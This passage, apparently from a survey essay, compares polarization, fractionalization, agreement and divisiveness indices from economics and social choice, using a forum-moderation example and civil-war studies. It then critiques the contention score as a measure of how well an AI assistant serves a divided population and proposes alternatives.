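Something similar can happen on the forum. Suppose 30 members are at 0, 40 are at 0.5 and 30 are at 1. Then 20 of the 40 moderates move to 0.05 and the other 20 move to 0.95. With *a* = 1, the classical index falls from 0.138 to 0.128, while the version with squared distance rises from 0.096 to 0.121.

Squared distance corrects the ranking but doesn't remove its cause. Members at 0 and members at 0.05 want almost the same rules, but both formulas treat them as separate groups and don't combine them when measuring group size. If the former moderates had moved all the way to 0 and 1, either index would have been 0.25, about twice as high. A tiny difference in positions can therefore roughly halve the score. In a second example by Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, where many small groups form two loose clusters, squared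 distance also gives the unexpected ranking once *a* reaches about 1.45.

This weakness is likely to matter for surveys about AI systems. If members describe the rules they want in their own words, few answers will be identical, and somebody has to decide which ones belong together. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, avoid this problem for positions on a continuous scale by describing the population with a density function, a smooth curve that is high where many people have similar positions. Identification then depends on the height of the curve at a person's own position, so nobody has to draw boundaries between groups. The formula is otherwise much the same, except that *a* has to be between 0.25 and 1. They also show how to estimate the index from a sample.

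The continuous version would suit the moderation survey's scale from free speech to protection from harm, but not ten rulebooks with no order among them. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol suspect that its proof also depends on the assumption of infinitely small groups, and that removing this assumption would allow additional formulas.

Conflict values also stop at 1, so two rulebooks that are already mutually exclusive can't get a higher value, however much more extreme one of them becomes. If alienation levels off like this, it is no longer convex, and Axiom 2 fails. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol say that a researcher who believes antagonism does level off can drop Axiom 2 and keep the other axioms. They also show that with *a* = 1, Axiom 3 holds for any alienation function that never decreases, so *a* = 1 is the safest choice for conflict values, whether or not they are all 0 or 1.

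### Which ranking to use

Fractionalization is the right measure for random encounters between individuals, such as how often two random forum members would disagree about the rules. The ten-camp forum is worse by this measure. It also leaves more members without the rules they want. Whichever camp's rulebook the forum adopts, 90 members lose out on the ten-camp forum, compared with 50 on the two-camp forum.

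Polarization is more relevant if the owner fears an organized fight over the rules. Fifty people who all want the same thing can threaten to leave together or campaign for a new owner. A camp of ten has less power and would have to find allies among people whose goals are incompatible with its own. Camps do sometimes make such alliances, for example against a rulebook they all dislike, but an index based only on group sizes and distances can't predict them.

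*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) uses a theory that makes the choice between the two measures depend less on intuition. In it, groups compete for a prize by contributing time, effort or money, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total contribution. The prize can be private or public. The winners divide a private prize, such as oil revenue, among themselves, and the losers don't care who won it. A public prize, such as political power or religious dominance, doesn't shrink when more people share it, and how much the losers suffer depends on how far their own wishes are from the winners'.

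If people care as much about the other members of their group as about themselves, the theory predicts roughly the following:

intensity of conflict = (public share of the prize) × polarization + (private share of the prize) × fractionalization

Polarization here is the Esteban–Ray index with *a* = 1. It drops out for a purely private prize because a larger group splits the winnings among more people. Each member has less to gain, which cancels the extra weight on group size. If people care less about the rest of their group, both terms shrink and the Greenberg–Gini index starts to matter, though it matters less in larger populations.

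A moderation policy that applies to everybody looks much more like a public prize than a private one. One member's benefit from a strict rule doesn't reduce another's, and members who prefer lenient rules suffer more from a very strict rule than from a slightly strict one. If the theory is right, polarization should be a better guide than fractionalization to how hard members will fight over the forum's rules. Fractionalization would be more useful for a quarrel over a few paid moderator jobs, which are closer to a private prize.

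### Evidence from civil wars

Economists and political scientists have tested these indices mainly on armed conflict within countries. Several well-known studies from the early 2000s used ethnic fractionalization to predict civil war and found no significant effect. Many researchers concluded that ethnic divisions were not an important cause of war.

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol suspected that the studies had used the wrong index. Their data covered 138 countries from 1960 to 1999 in five-year periods. They estimated the chance that a country was in a civil war, accounting for income, population, exports of raw materials, mountainous terrain, scattered territory and democracy. Ethnic fractionalization was again not significant at the 5% level. Ethnic polarization was clearly significant, both when it replaced fractionalization and when they included both indices. Raising polarization from the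 average of 0.51 on the Reynal-Querol scale to Guinea's 0.84 almost doubled the predicted probability of war.

The two indices can differ widely. In Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data, Guatemala's population was 55% Ladino, 42% Maya and 3% other groups, which gives a polarization of 0.96, close to the maximum, but a fractionalization of only 0.52. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that nine of the ten most ethnically polarized countries had had a civil war between 1960 and 1995, compared with four of the ten most fractionalized. Across countries, the two indices rise together when fractionalization is low, but when it is high, more fractionalization tends to go with less polarization.

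Schneider and Wiesehomeier dispute this result in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, a comment with the same title as the article it criticizes. They object that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol counted every period in which a war was going on, so a long war counted several times, and the causes that start a war may differ from those that keep it going. When Schneider and Wiesehomeier looked only at outbreaks, the effect of ethnic polarization shrank and lost its statistical significance, except when they used a more comprehensive list of ethnic groups and included conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year.

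Schneider and Wiesehomeier also showed how much the scores depend on who defines the groups. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol had treated all Christians as one religious group, but counted syncretic cults, which mix elements of several religions, separately. Schneider and Wiesehomeier separated Protestants from Catholics and dropped the syncretic category. The United Kingdom's polarization score rose from 0.14 to 0.55, and Peru's fell from 0.88 to 0.36. Such large changes, with no change in what anybody believes, are a serious problem for an index meant to measure division.

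Esteban and colleagues revisited the question using data from 138 countries up to 2008. They used distances between languages to approximate the distances between ethnic groups. Spanish and Catalan, for instance, share seven branches of the language family tree, while Spanish and Basque share none. Both polarization and fractionalization now predicted conflict. Moving from a country at the 20th percentile of polarization to one at the 80th, with everything else average, raised the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%. The same move in fractionalization raised it from about 12% to 25%.

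The Greenberg–Gini index, divided by population size, had a negative effect in the main results. Esteban and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups in these conflicts were unusually cohesive. A contention score with partial conflict values has the same form, so a high score may not predict trouble.

Their theory also predicts that polarization matters more where the prize is more public. Esteban and colleagues tested this using oil reserves as a sign of private prizes and autocracy as a sign of public ones, since whoever controls an autocratic state can impose their policies on everybody else. The results supported the prediction. Polarization also stayed highly significant when they repeated the analysis for outbreaks of conflict. This partly answers Schneider and Wiesehomeier, but the new tests used the low threshold of 25 deaths a year, where Schneider and Wiesehomeier had also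 found an effect. The evidence that polarization helps start large wars remains weaker.

Distances mattered especially when the population was divided very finely. With the original list of ethnic groups, a version of polarization that treated all groups as equally distant predicted conflict about as well as the one with language distances. Esteban and colleagues then switched to a database that counts every language as a separate group, which gives Mexico 291 groups instead of four. Polarization with distances still predicted conflict, but the version without distances had no significant effect, and neither did fractionalization. Most countries look very fragmented if every dialect counts as a completely different group, but distances let similar groups count as nearly the same. Sorting the forum's members into dozens of groups with slightly different rulebooks would cause the same problem,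 and graded conflict values would be the obvious remedy.

All of these studies are correlational, and disputes over deleted posts are very different from civil wars. But the studies show that researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether division matters by applying different indices to the same countries. An AI developer who reports only a contention score has also chosen one index over others, perhaps without noticing.

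Nobody seems to have scored an AI system with an Esteban–Ray or Reynal-Querol index. Anyone who has collected the goals and conflict values for a contention score already has the data, so the calculation would take little extra work. The result would describe how divided people are much better than how well the system serves them. An assistant whose goal no one else shared, for example, would be a group of one and would barely change the index.

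## Agreement, diversity and polarization in people's rankings

To calculate an Esteban–Ray index for the forum, somebody has to decide how far apart any two rulebooks are. Rankings make that unnecessary. If members rank the same three responses to a rude post (remove it, label it or leave it up), we can calculate the distance between two members from their rankings. Rankings also suit AI evaluation, because developers already show people several answers from a model and ask which they prefer. Most people can do that even if they couldn't place themselves on a line from lenient to strict.

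The usual distance between two rankings is the swap distance, the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one ranking into the other. Turning remove–label–leave into label–remove–leave takes one swap. Turning it into its exact reverse, leave–label–remove, takes three, the most possible with three options. The swap distance also equals the number of pairs of options that two people put in a different order.

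Rankings don't record how strongly anybody feels. A member who finds a label almost as good as removal counts the same as one who thinks labels are useless.

### The agreement index

The agreement index, *A*, compares the options two at a time. For each pair it takes the gap between the share of people who prefer one option and the share who prefer the other, and then averages the gaps:

*A* = average over all pairs of |share preferring *x* to *y* − share preferring *y* to *x*|

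Suppose 50 of the forum's 100 members rank remove–label–leave, 30 rank label–remove–leave and 20 rank leave–label–remove. Removing and labelling tie at 50 each, so the gap between them is 0. Removing and labelling each beat leaving the post up by 80 to 20, so those gaps are both 0.6. *A* is the average of the three gaps, 0.4. It would be 1 if everybody had the same ranking and 0 if every pair were tied.

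The index depends heavily on which options are on the list. Suppose half the members rank the three responses in one order and half in the reverse order, so *A* is 0. If the list gains a fourth option that everybody ranks last, such as publishing the poster's home address, three of the six pairs are unanimous and *A* rises to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind. An evaluation padded with obviously bad answers will therefore show more agreement than one that includes only plausible ones.

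### Axioms for agreement

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, proved that *A* is the only measure with five particular properties. Four of them are hard to object to:

- Copying the whole group any number of times doesn't change the score.
- Renaming the options doesn't change it either.
- The score reaches 0 for some group and 1 for some group.
- If people agree on everything except one pair of options, the score rises when somebody joins the side that most of the others are on.

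The fifth property, strong independence, is more debatable. It requires the score to rise by the same amount whenever someone swaps two neighbouring options to join a side that already has at least half the group, however large that side is. Under *A*, going from a 50–50 split to 60–40 therefore adds 0.2 to the agreement on that pair, the same as going from 90–10 to unanimity.

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz also tried requiring instead that the effect of a swap be proportional to the majority's lead among the other people. Together with the other four properties, this gives a measure that squares each gap before averaging. Going from 50–50 to 60–40 then adds only 0.04, while going from 90–10 to unanimity adds 0.36.

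Subtracting the squared version from 1 gives the 2017 form of the contention score, rescaled to a maximum of 1 and averaged over all pairs of options. Gibraltar's 95.9% vote to remain in the European Union had a contention of 0.16, but its 1 − *A* is 0.08. This is because contention depends on how often two random people disagree, whereas 1 − *A* is twice the share of people on the losing side. *A* therefore suits an owner who worries about how many members get outvoted, and the squared version suits one who worries about quarrels between members.

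The requirement about copying a group also rules out a popular alternative, the average similarity between all pairs of different people. If two people share a ranking and a third has the reverse, that average is 1/3, but it rises to 7/15 when there are two copies of each person. The 2025 contention formula does not meet this requirement either.

In *Measuring polarization in preferences*, Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015) derived 1 − *A* as a measure of polarization. With only two options, a population is most polarized when it splits in half and least polarized when everybody agrees. They extended this idea to longer rankings by adding up the polarization over all pairs of options, and showed that 1 − *A* is the only measure of this kind that meets their conditions.

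In a follow-up, *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences*, Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2017) let some pairs count more than others and proved that two axioms lead to a weighted average of this kind. Regularity requires a score of 0 for unanimity and 1 for two equal camps with opposite rankings. Additivity applies when two groups' majorities don't contradict each other on any pair, and requires the merged group's score to be the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by group size. The forum's owner could use such weights to count a dispute over whether to remove a post or leave it up more heavily than one over whether to remove or label it. As printed, the paper's unweighted formula gives two equal, opposed camps 0.5 instead of the required 1, so it needs to be doubled.

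### Telling opposed camps from scattered opinions

1 − *A* is a flawed measure of polarization because, as mentioned earlier, it gives the same score to two opposed camps and to a population that holds every ranking equally often. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz had already noticed this and saw arguments for ranking either population above the other. People within each opposed camp agree, but the camps may be more likely to fight.

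Faliszewski and colleagues responded in 2023 with separate indices for diversity and polarization, both built from *k*-Kemeny distances. The 1-Kemeny distance is the smallest possible total swap distance between everybody's rankings and one common ranking. The 2-Kemeny distance is the smallest possible total when two rankings are chosen and each person's distance is counted to the nearer one. Larger values of *k* extend this to three or more rankings.

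Polarization is the drop in distance from one ranking to two, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

polarization = 2 × (1-Kemeny distance − 2-Kemeny distance) ÷ (number of people × number of pairs of options)

On the forum with groups of 50, 30 and 20, the best single ranking is remove–label–leave. The 30 members who put labelling first are one swap away from it and the 20 who want posts left up are three swaps away, so the total distance is 90 swaps. If the owner adds leave–label–remove as a second ranking, those 20 members are at distance 0 and the total falls to 30. Polarization is 2 × (90 − 30) ÷ (100 × 3), or 0.4.

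As long as majority preferences don't form a cycle, 1 − *A* equals twice the 1-Kemeny distance divided by the same product, the number of people times the number of pairs. On this forum, 1 − *A* is 0.6. Having two rankings to choose from instead of one removes 0.4 of that disagreement and leaves 0.2. We can therefore also read the polarization index as the gain from having a second policy.

The diversity index uses the whole series of distances:

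diversity = (1-Kemeny distance + 2-Kemeny distance ÷ 2 + 3-Kemeny distance ÷ 3 + …) ÷ (number of people × number of pairs of options)

A diverse population scores high because its members stay far from the nearest ranking even when there are several to choose from. The scale is awkward because two opposed camps always score 0.5, which is higher than one might expect, and the highest possible score depends on the numbers of options and people. Faliszewski and colleagues say a better normalization would be desirable.

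### How the number of options affects the score

An example with six people ranking three options is small enough to work out by hand. In one version, three people rank "remove" first, "label" second and "leave" third, and the other three rank them in the reverse order. In the other version, each person has a different one of the six possible rankings.

| | Two opposed camps | All six rankings |
|---|---|---|
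| Agreement index | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the best single ranking | 9 | 9 |
| Distance to the best two rankings | 0 | 4 |
| Polarization index | 1 | 0.56 |
| Diversity index | 0.5 | 0.71 |

For the group with all six rankings, the distances from any single ranking to the six people's rankings are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 9. With two opposite rankings, the four people who hold neither are each one swap from the nearer one, so the total is 4. Polarization is 2 × (9 − 4) ÷ (6 × 3), or about 0.56.

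The index distinguishes the two groups, but 0.56 is high for people whose opinions are as scattered as they could be. It is this high because there are only three options. Everyone's ranking is within one swap of either remove–label–leave or its reverse, so dividing the group into two camps describes it quite well. With more options, most rankings are roughly halfway between any two opposites, so describing the group with two opposite rankings instead of one brings people only slightly closer to the nearest ranking.

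The next table shows the polarization index of a population in which every ranking is equally common. Faliszewski and colleagues report the values for eight or more options, and the others follow from the formula.

| Number of options | Polarization index |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.232 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.054 |
| 500 | 0.024 |

A polarization score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many options people ranked. With eight options it would be strong evidence of two camps, but with three, scattered opinions alone would produce a higher score. With two options, the index cannot distinguish scattered opinions from polarized ones. Tests that offer few answers, as many AI evaluations do, should at least report the score that scattered opinions would produce alongside the measured score.

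Small groups cause a similar problem. If only two people rank the answers, two rankings always fit them perfectly, and the index is the swap distance between their rankings divided by the maximum possible distance. Two people who ranked at random would have an average index of 0.5, however many answers they ranked.

The index is also designed to detect exactly two camps. Suppose the forum has three equal camps whose rankings are remove–label–leave, label–leave–remove and leave–remove–label. Everyone within a camp agrees, yet the forum scores only 0.44, which is lower than the score for six people with six different rankings. An owner who suspects three camps can check whether the distance drops sharply when a third ranking is added, as it does here, to 0.

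### Computing the distances

Finding even the best single ranking is NP-hard with as few as four voters, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. This hardly matters for short lists. Five options have 120 possible rankings and 7,140 pairs of rankings, which a computer can check in moments. Eight options have about 813 million pairs, and with 20 options checking every pair is infeasible.

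Faliszewski and colleagues get around this by treating the problem like choosing sites for warehouses. The people are customers, the rankings are possible sites, and the aim is to minimize the total distance from customers to their nearest warehouses. They prove that using only submitted rankings at most doubles the minimum total. With the best algorithms for the warehouse problem, this guarantees a total no more than 5.4 times the minimum.

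Those algorithms are difficult to program, so the experiments used a simpler local search, which keeps replacing one chosen ranking with another as long as the total distance falls. Its guarantee is weaker: the total it finds can be up to 10 times the minimum. Such guarantees are less reassuring for the polarization index than for the distances, because the index is a difference between two distances, and overestimating the 2-Kemeny distance makes a divided group look less polarized than it is. This error cannot occur when a group splits into two camps whose members agree completely, because the 2-Kemeny distance is then zero and the guarantee forces the search to find it exactly.

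To test the indices, Faliszewski and colleagues generated 292 elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters each, some of them based on real votes. They measured how far each election was from perfect agreement, perfect polarization and near-perfect diversity. The index for each property fell as the distance from that extreme grew, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in all three cases. This is good evidence that the indices measure what they were designed to measure, though both the indices and the distances rely on swap distance. Elections based on votes cast in Dublin in 2002 scored as fairly diverse, not polarized.

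### When people tick every answer they accept

Because ranking a long list is tiring, an evaluator could instead ask people to tick every answer they find acceptable, which social choice theorists call approval voting. In their 2026 paper on approval votes, Faliszewski and colleagues first tried the obvious adaptation of *A*. They took the gap between the shares of voters who approve and disapprove of each candidate, then averaged the gaps across candidates.

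The agreement index can mislead when voters form parties. Suppose the voters and candidates both divide into equal parties, and each voter approves all of their own party's candidates and no others. With two parties, each candidate has the approval of half the voters, so agreement is 0. With three parties it is 0.33, with four it is 0.50, and with 60 parties of one voter each it is 0.97. The index rises as the population splits into more parties because the voters outside a party all withhold approval from its candidates, and the formula counts this as agreement.

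Whether that is a mistake depends on why a box was left empty. Faliszewski and colleagues accept that shared disapproval may be real agreement in a parliament. That interpretation is less convincing in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget and can often tick only a few projects. Similarly, an annotator asked to tick the best answers hasn't necessarily rejected the others.

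The problem arises because the index depends on how many candidates people approve. It averages 0.10 when voters tick each box at random with a probability of one half, and 0.49 when the probability is one quarter, although their choices are equally unrelated in both cases. Faliszewski and colleagues tried several normalizations to correct this. One of the best averages the correlation between the ticks of every pair of voters. Both sets of random votes then score 0.02.

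Normalization keeps the index from rising just because people tick fewer boxes. The normalized index still can't distinguish two equal parties from ten, since any number of equal parties scores 0. Telling them apart requires diversity and polarization indices, which again depend on sorting voters into groups. Polarization is the increase in agreement when voters are split into the two most like-minded groups. Diversity is the disagreement that remains within groups, averaged over the best divisions into one to five groups.

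To apply this to the two forums, suppose their members vote on 100 proposed rules, and each rule has the approval of exactly one camp. These are the exact values of the formulas:

| Forum | Agreement without normalization | Agreement based on correlation | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps of 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Ten camps of 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

An owner who used the index without normalization would conclude that the ten-camp forum was close to consensus. The other three columns are much more accurate, showing no overall agreement, a wide range of views and little sign of a two-way split. In practice the numbers will be less exact because a computer can't try every way of grouping the voters. For example, the method that Faliszewski and colleagues used gave two equal parties a diversity of 0.25 instead of 0.20.

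On the three normalized indices, most of the real elections tested showed little polarization and more diversity than agreement. French presidential elections were relatively polarized, but votes on Pol.is, an online platform where people respond to each other's comments, were not. Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call three or four hostile camps maximally polarized, and they leave an index for that to future work.

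### Which proposal divides people?

All these indices describe a whole population, but an owner deciding what to discuss next needs to know which proposal causes the disagreement. Navarrete and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of this, called divisiveness, and applied it to preferences about policy proposals that they had collected online during the 2022 presidential campaigns in France and Brazil.

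To measure how divisive removal is, the owner first splits the members into those who prefer removal to labelling and those who prefer the reverse. The owner then compares how highly the two groups rank removal, using the average number of options that each group places below it. The owner repeats the comparison after splitting the members by whether they prefer removal to leaving the post up. Divisiveness is the average of the two differences. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, divide by the largest possible difference so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

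With two opposed camps, removal scores 1 because one camp places both other options below it and the other camp places neither below it. Leaving the post up also scores 1, and labelling scores 0 because everybody puts it in the middle. If all six rankings are equally common, each option scores 0.67. So unlike *A*, divisiveness distinguishes the two populations. But Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that *A* requires only choices between two options, while divisiveness also requires knowing how often each option comes first among three.

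For the population with every ranking, Colley and colleagues give a lower value, 1/(m − 1) for m options. With three options that is 0.5, but counting the rankings gives 0.67. They seem to overlook that people who prefer removing the post to labelling it are also more likely to prefer removing it to leaving it up. The gap is larger for longer lists. With 15 options their formula gives 0.07, while the figures in Ouaguenouni and colleagues' example give 0.38.

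The original measure also doesn't account for the sizes of the two groups. If 5% of people rank an option first and 95% rank it last, its divisiveness is 1, the same as for an even split. That may suit an owner looking for neglected minorities, but it would be a poor way to find the disputes that split the forum. Colley and colleagues add an exponent that gives more weight to groups of similar size, which connects the measure to Esteban and Ray's. With the exponent at its maximum, the option with 5% support scores only 0.19.

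A simpler idea is to call a proposal divisive if its position varies a lot from one ranking to another. Endriss (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, shows why variance is an unsuitable measure of this. Suppose one person ranks five proposals *abcde* and another ranks them *badce*. Both put *e* last, so its variance is 0. Now add 120 people who hold each of the 120 possible rankings once. They treat all five proposals alike, so they shouldn't affect which is the most divisive. But *e* now has the highest variance, because the first two people's rankings put it further from the average position overall than any other proposal.

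### Endriss's impossibility theorems

Endriss then asks whether any method could do better. He considers every rule that takes people's rankings and returns the most divisive proposal, or several if there is a tie, and proves three impossibility theorems. All three involve Position Unanimity, which forbids a rule from returning a proposal that everybody ranks in the same position, unless all the rankings are identical.

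The most surprising theorem combines Position Unanimity with three other axioms. Anonymity requires the rule to treat all people alike, and Neutrality requires it to treat all proposals alike. Clone Consistency is meant to make it treat similar proposals similarly. Two proposals are clones if they are next to each other in everybody's ranking. Under Clone Consistency, a rule that selects two proposals that aren't clones of each other must also select all of their clones.

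Two people are enough to show that no rule can satisfy all four axioms. One ranks the proposals *abc* and the other *cba*:

1. Both people put *b* in the middle, so Position Unanimity excludes it.
2. Exchanging the names *a* and *c* has the same effect as exchanging the two people. By Anonymity and Neutrality, the rule must therefore select both *a* and *c* or neither.
3. It has to select something, so it selects *a* and *c*.
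4. These two aren't clones of each other, but *a* and *b* are, because they are neighbours in both rankings. Clone Consistency therefore requires the rule to select *b* as well, which contradicts step 1.

In the forum example, *a* is removing the post, *b* is labelling it and *c* is leaving it up. Clone Consistency seems to be the weak point. It treats labelling as a clone of both removing the post and leaving it up, although the members see those two as opposites. A middle option always has neighbours on both sides, but that doesn't make it as divisive as they are. Endriss suggests that his version of the axiom may be too narrow, but defends the idea that similar proposals deserve similar treatment.

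A second theorem concerns methods built on an index for the whole population, such as *A* or the polarization index. One could move a proposal to the top of everybody's ranking, recalculate the index, and call the proposal divisive if disagreement falls a lot. Endriss proves that no method of this kind satisfies Position Unanimity, provided the index treats all proposals alike. If two people rank three proposals *abc* and *cba*, moving any proposal to the top leaves them in complete disagreement about the other two. All three proposals therefore tie, including *b*, which both people rank second. Endriss explains that such a method does not distinguish between being divisive and making other proposals look divisive by pushing them apart.

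The remaining theorem matters to an owner who wants to discuss only proposals with a chance of winning. Such an owner might exclude any proposal if everybody prefers some other proposal to it. If one person ranks *abc* and another ranks *acb*, this rule excludes *b* and *c* and leaves only *a*, the one proposal whose position they agree on. The rule therefore conflicts even with a weaker form of Position Unanimity, which allows a proposal that everyone ranks in the same position to be selected only if all the others are selected too.

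The theorems also apply to methods that score or rank proposals by divisiveness, because either kind of method would identify the most divisive ones. Endriss warns against concluding that measuring divisiveness is pointless, and the theorems don't show that. A designer can give up one of the axioms. For instance, Navarrete and colleagues' measure selects *a* and *c* in the two-person example, which is the right answer, and violates only Clone Consistency there, which seems acceptable. *A* and the polarization index can still describe a whole population. The theorems only prevent an owner from using those indices, in the way Endriss considers, to decide which proposal is most divisive.

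## Separating the AI system's misalignment from people's conflict with each other

The contention score is the only index discussed so far that was designed to include AI systems. It counts them as extra members of the population, and the resulting number is a very poor measure of how well the moderation assistant serves the forum.

### Adding the assistant to the population

The two-camp forum, with 50 strict and 50 lenient members, has a contention score of 0.505 without an assistant. The table shows the score after the owner adds either one assistant or 100 copies, all with the same goal. The assistant that opposes everyone might delete posts at random, which neither camp wants. The compromise assistant follows rules that have a conflict value of 0.2 with each camp's goal.

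| Assistant | Score with one assistant | Score with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with one camp | 0.505 | 0.377 |
| Opposes everyone | 0.515 | 0.628 |
| Compromise | 0.499 | 0.226 |
| Has no goal | 0.495 | 0.126 |

With one assistant, about 98% of the pairs consist of two people, so the assistant's behavior can change the score by at most 0.02.

With 100 copies, the assistant has a large effect on the score, but partly in the wrong direction. If all the copies side with the strict camp, the score falls from 0.505 to 0.377 because the copies agree with the strict members and with each other, although the 50 lenient members are no better off. Enough copies can even make a hostile assistant look well aligned. If 10,000 copies oppose every member, the score falls to 0.02, since nearly every pair consists of two copies with the same goal.

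The idle copies get the lowest score. A developer who had to reach a target score could therefore do better by adding software that does nothing than by finding a compromise. This is a serious weakness if, as Kierans and colleagues suggest, governments might require new AI models to reach certain scores.

An idle moderation assistant isn't neutral either, because it leaves every post up, which is roughly what the lenient camp wants. Kierans and colleagues allow an exception to their rule that agents without a goal conflict with nobody. If some agents are trying to persuade others, an evaluator can assign a conflict value between having a goal and having none. Extending this exception to inaction would help here. If the evaluator scores idleness as conflicting fully with the strict camp's goal, one idle assistant scores 0.505, the same as one that openly sides with the lenient camp.

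The number of people affects the score as much as the number of copies does. In their shopping example, Kierans and colleagues remark that it is easy to add more agents of any kind and recalculate. With one customer, one retailer and one recommender system, the score for household goods was 0.42. With 100 customers who all have the first customer's goals and weights, it would be 0.02. The recommender system would treat each customer just as badly as before, but the score would fall because the customers' agreement with each other outweighs everything else in it.

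A language model that holds a thousand conversations at once could count as one agent or as a thousand, and the contention model has no rule for deciding. Kierans and colleagues mention that one could change how often each kind of agent is drawn, or scale up parts of the population, but they advise against it because they want the model to help align AI more fairly. Such changes wouldn't solve the counting problem anyway, because giving one assistant half of the draws would have much the same effect as adding 100 copies of it.

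### Three kinds of pairs

The contention score mixes three averages, which an evaluator can simply report separately:

- people–people conflict, between two members
- system–people conflict, between an assistant and a member
- system–system conflict, between two assistants

The combined score averages these three numbers, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. With 100 members and 100 copies that side with the strict camp, about 25% of the pairs are people–people, 50% are system–people and 25% are system–system. Their average conflicts are 0.505, 0.5 and 0, so the combined score is 0.377.

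Once the averages are separate, adding copies of the same assistant no longer changes how misaligned it appears. If the assistant sides with one camp, system–people conflict is 0.5 whether there is one copy or ten thousand.

System–system conflict matters when the assistants have different goals. Suppose every member has a personal assistant with exactly the same goals as its user. Fifty assistants are then strict and 50 are lenient, and their conflict with each other, 0.505, simply reflects the conflict between their users. The average system–people conflict is still 0.5, although no assistant conflicts with its own user. An evaluator of personal assistants should therefore also split system–people conflict into each assistant's conflict with its own user and its conflict with everyone else. The first measures loyalty, and the second indicates what a loyal assistant might do to other people.

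### System-to-people conflict

For a single assistant that serves the whole forum, the useful part is the average conflict value between the assistant's goal and each member's goal. This is the system-to-people conflict, *D*:

*D* = (sum of the conflict values between the system's goal and each person's goal) ÷ (number of people)

If the assistant changes its goal from time to time, one also averages over the goals it pursues. Four assistants on the two-camp forum illustrate how *D* works:

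- An assistant that always sides with the strict camp has a conflict of 0 with 50 members and 1 with the other 50, so *D* is 0.5.
- An assistant that alternates, enforcing strict rules one week and lenient rules the next, has an average conflict of 0.5 with every member, so *D* is again 0.5.
- A hostile assistant, which opposes everyone, has a *D* of 1.
- The compromise assistant has a *D* of 0.2.

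This ranking is much more sensible than the contention score's. *D* gives the first two assistants the same score, although one always fails half the members and the other fails every member half the time. Whether that difference should count depends on how one combines scores across people.

*D* also doesn't separate bad design from disagreement among the members. Separating them requires subtracting a baseline from *D*. The two obvious candidates are the members' conflict with each other and the lowest conflict any assistant could reach, and they lead to very different results.

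### Subtracting people's own disagreement

Statisticians and ecologists already have a formula that compares two groups while allowing for the variety within each. Applied to an assistant and its users, it is:

excess = 2*D* − (average conflict between two people) − (average conflict between two of the system's own choices)

The formula counts *D* twice so that the result is 0 when the system's choices are spread exactly like the people's goals. For the same reason, the other two averages use sampling with replacement, so the members' average conflict is 0.5 instead of 0.505.

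| Assistant | *D* | Conflict between people | Conflict between the system's own choices | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with one camp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternates evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hostile | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Compromise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

Ecologists call the average within each group Rao's quadratic entropy. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines it as the expected dissimilarity between two species drawn independently from a community. A forest with ten kinds of beetle has a lower value than one with a beetle, a fern, an owl and six other very different species, provided the species in each forest are about equally common. If we replace dissimilarities with conflict values, and animals and plants with members, Rao's entropy is the contention score for members drawn with replacement.

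The whole formula is a version of the energy distance, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic et al., 2013) extends the energy distance from ordinary distances to a broader class of dissimilarities. *Schoenberg-Rao distances* (Hadjeres and Nielsen, 2020) derives half of the formula directly from Rao's entropy and uses it to train and compare machine learning models.

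### Why the excess can be negative

The compromise assistant scores −0.1, but a distance can't be negative. Hadjeres and Nielsen prove that the formula avoids negative values for all distributions only if the dissimilarities meet a condition that Sejdinovic and colleagues call negative type. Among other things, this condition requires the square roots of the dissimilarities to obey the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

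The compromise breaks this rule. The square root of 0.2 is about 0.45, so the route from the strict camp to the lenient camp through the compromise has a length of about 0.89, while the direct route has a length of 1. The excess for a compromise halfway between the camps is negative whenever its conflict with each camp is below 0.25.

Ecologists have run into the same problem when comparing the diversity of several habitats pooled together with the habitats' average diversity. Pooling equally weighted habitats should not lower diversity, but Chiu and Chao (2014) note in *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* that it can with some common ways of measuring the distance between species. The forum's members have a Rao's entropy of 0.5 and the compromise assistant, which never varies, has 0, so the average is 0.25. Pooling them with equal weight gives only 0.225.

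The conflict values themselves are fine. Two camps can find each other's rules intolerable and both be fairly happy with a third set. Good compromises have this property, and a measure of alignment should account for them.

### Why it can rank the alternating assistant first

Treating the excess as a distance makes 0 a perfect score and the alternating assistant the best of the four. If lower values count as better even below 0, the compromise scores best, but only because its conflict with each camp is so low. A slightly worse compromise, with a conflict of 0.3, has an excess of 0.1 and scores worse than the alternating assistant, which has an excess of 0. Yet every member is better off on average with this compromise, because its *D* is 0.3 and the alternating assistant's is 0.5.

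This happens because the formula subtracts the conflict between the system's own choices. The alternating assistant contradicts itself every week, which lowers its excess by 0.5.

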